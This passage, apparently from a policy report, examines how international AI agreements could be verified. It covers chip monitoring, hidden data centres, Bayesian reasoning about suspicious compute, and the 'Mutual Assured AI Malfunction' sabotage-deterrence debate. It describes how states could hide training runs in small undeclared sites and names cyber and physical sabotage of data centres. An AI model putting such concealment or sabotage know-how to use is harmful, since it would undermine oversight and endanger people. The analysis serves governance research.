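Another approach would make the hardware less flexible. Large training runs require chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still serve customers but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. This would create a physical difference between permitted and forbidden uses that ordinary data centres lack.

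Inspectors who test an AI model need proof that it is the one in use, and that proof must not reveal the model's secrets. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could help. But even a test of the right model may miss a dangerous ability, because the science of testing AI models is immature.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are fairly optimistic about checking large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months. They describe six largely independent methods:

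- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as electricity use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Governments could start on the last three soonest, since they need no new technology. Much of the equipment for the others didn't exist, or no one had seriously tried to defeat it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) later described a way to collect raw evidence of how a known group of chips is being used, but it does not cover undeclared chips.

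Baker and colleagues think that if these methods work, the United States could replace some country-wide chip bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. Openness would then help reassure other countries about a Chinese data centre, as it partly did about Brazil's enrichment plant.

### Chips that nobody declares

Undeclared chips are a much bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave around a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on how many chips someone could be hiding and isn't evidence of a secret data centre.

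How well satellites could find a hidden site depends mainly on its size. The times in the table use the same assumptions about speed as before.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power needed | What an outsider could see | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to do 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled equipment, unusual on a building that size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 80 years |
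| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

Small hidden sites hardly matter if the danger starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, but a single shipping container could be enough if it starts at 10²⁴. The estimate of what satellites can find rests on one study, which detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in that study was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Several small sites might also train one model together if the technology for linking them improves.

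Tracking chips from the factory onwards would be easier, because very few companies can make them. This would help with new chips, but inspectors would still have to find existing ones.

Monitoring chips would also miss some of the research that reduces the number of chips a project needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements behind two leading models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these improvements with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few for any known method to detect reliably. They would often need far more chips to test whether an idea still worked at full scale, so inspectors would be more likely to notice those tests.

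An inspectorate for compute could therefore give fairly good assurance about declared data centres once the technology matures. That assurance would be much narrower than the IAEA's broader conclusion, which covers a whole country.

### When the evidence barely moves anyone

Almost any rich country would want a large data centre, whatever it planned to do with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of states with a dangerous AI project would build one, and 80 per cent of states without such a project. The likelihood ratio is:

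0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19

The data centre multiplies the odds by 1.19, which raises a trusting analyst's estimate from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent and a suspicious analyst's from 30 per cent to 34 per cent. The nuclear surplus, with a ratio of 3, raised the same starting estimates to 3 per cent and 56 per cent. The trusting analyst would need 27 independent findings as weak as the data centre to reach even odds, compared with five as strong as the nuclear surplus.

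Seeing a data centre therefore changes observers' views only slightly. If those views rest mostly on whether the owner is a friend or a rival, political alignment may matter more for compute than for plutonium. American export rules fit this idea, since they depend on where a company has its headquarters. But nobody has measured how governments revise their views in response to data centres, and the ratio of 1.19 is only a guess.

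A site hidden from the electricity company, or one whose staff all came from a weapons laboratory, would be stronger evidence because it would be much harder to explain innocently. Ordinary secrecy would be weaker evidence than it is at a nuclear plant, because every AI company has trade secrets.

### One data centre in three countries

Imagine the same data centre in Japan, a Gulf state and China. It has 100,000 H100s, draws about 100 megawatts, and belongs to a local company that rents it to other businesses. At the speed assumed earlier, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Satellites could find it in any of the three countries, but couldn't show what it was computing.

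| Location | Seen from | Could know | Would probably infer | Could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Washington | Chip numbers from the seller, and customers if Tokyo helps | Ordinary business, or military work it would welcome | Sell more chips, or ask for checks on customers |
| Japan | Beijing | Size and power, company statements, whatever its spies find | Capacity that the American side could use in a war | Protest, spy, or restrict exports to Japan |
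| Gulf state | Washington | Chip numbers, and whatever the sales terms require the owner to report | Ordinary business, with some risk that Chinese companies get access | Add conditions or stop the next shipment |
| Gulf state | Beijing | Size and power, and more if Chinese companies are customers | Capacity it might rent, or that Washington might close to it | Offer trade, or press for access |
| China | Washington | Size and power, some sales records, intelligence | A possible military project behind a commercial one | Tighten export controls, spy, or in the extreme case attack |
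| China | Beijing | Whatever it orders the company to disclose | Little, since it can ask | Take over the chips for its own use |

Private ownership of computing power would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other. Americans know that the Chinese government can require companies to help it, and Chinese military researchers have drawn a similar conclusion about Google.

If Washington started with estimates of 1 per cent for Japan and 30 per cent for China, the data centre would move them to about 1 and 34 per cent. Beijing could start at 30 per cent for Japan and also finish at 34. Both would be using the same ratio, so neither would be biased by that test, although both might have chosen their starting estimates badly. The Gulf state is the hardest case, because both capitals might worry less about its own plans than about who rents the chips. A new contract can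 change the tenant while the building and its owner stay the same.

Inspecting how owners use their chips could provide stronger evidence. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless owners would accept inspection, compared with 30 per cent of dangerous ones. Dangerous owners would then be a third as likely to accept. Together with the evidence from the building, acceptance would lower a suspicious observer's estimate that the owner is dangerous from 30 per cent to about 15. Acceptance would change that estimate far more than the building did. Because the hardware is weak evidence, openness is more valuable for compute, as long as inspectors can tell one kind of work from another. They would still have to worry about a second data centre elsewhere.

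### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some writers think rivals won't wait for good inspections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the main contest to be over superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. They hope the threat alone would persuade states not to try. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres, and even physical strikes on chips and power supplies, among the possible methods of sabotage.

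MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on attacking first rather than retaliating. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) instead compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair but not encouraging, because inspectors had measured Iran's uranium before the attacks, and afterwards nobody outside the country could say where it was. Someone attacking a data centre would start with much less information. They could destroy the chips, but the operator might have already copied the trained model elsewhere.

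The most relevant criticism is that states can misread each other's computing capacity. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service. The United States mistakenly concludes that China is racing ahead, American officials order sabotage, and China retaliates. A rival might also miss a breakthrough that needed few chips. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.

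High stakes make the first mistake more likely. In the earlier example, a government has reason to act once it puts the chance of a dangerous project above 5 per cent. If its estimate is 4.5 per cent and it learns of an ordinary large data centre, the ratio of 1.19 raises that estimate to 5.3 per cent. The government would then have reason to attack because of a building that most harmless states would also have built.

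Critics have also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state loses the same thing by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat can restrain leaders only if they already believe a rival would attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* stresses the need for a clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI deterrence would work like the nuclear kind, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and the source of an attack less certain.

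Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that a threat that doesn't stop a project can still slow it and make the riskiest methods less attractive. The line they name is AI research carried out entirely by AI systems that design their own successors. Nuclear deterrence has operated with some vagueness, so an imprecise line may not be fatal. But this line is particularly hard to observe from outside, because the same chips could be running experiments that people had chosen. Telling the difference would require inspectors or spies inside the company.

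Their answer on secrecy is weaker. They write that if a rival protects its project against sabotage and refuses transparency despite repeated warnings, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But their policy would give even a state with a harmless cloud service a motive to do both, so such behavior would be weaker evidence of belligerence than they suggest.

To reduce the danger of mistakes, their version of MAIM includes talks about red lines, graduated responses and, eventually, inspections. The original proposal is also meant to spare data centres that only serve consumers. These measures would all help, but to spare consumer sites, governments would have to tell one use of the same chips from another, which they can't yet do reliably.

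Other proposals depend less on reading a rival correctly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, and worry that states will race because they expect whoever builds very capable AI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a country could survive being second, it would have less to lose by waiting for better evidence. If the possible loss were one-tenth as large, the threshold for sabotage would rise from 5 per cent to 50, and an ordinary data centre would no longer meet it.
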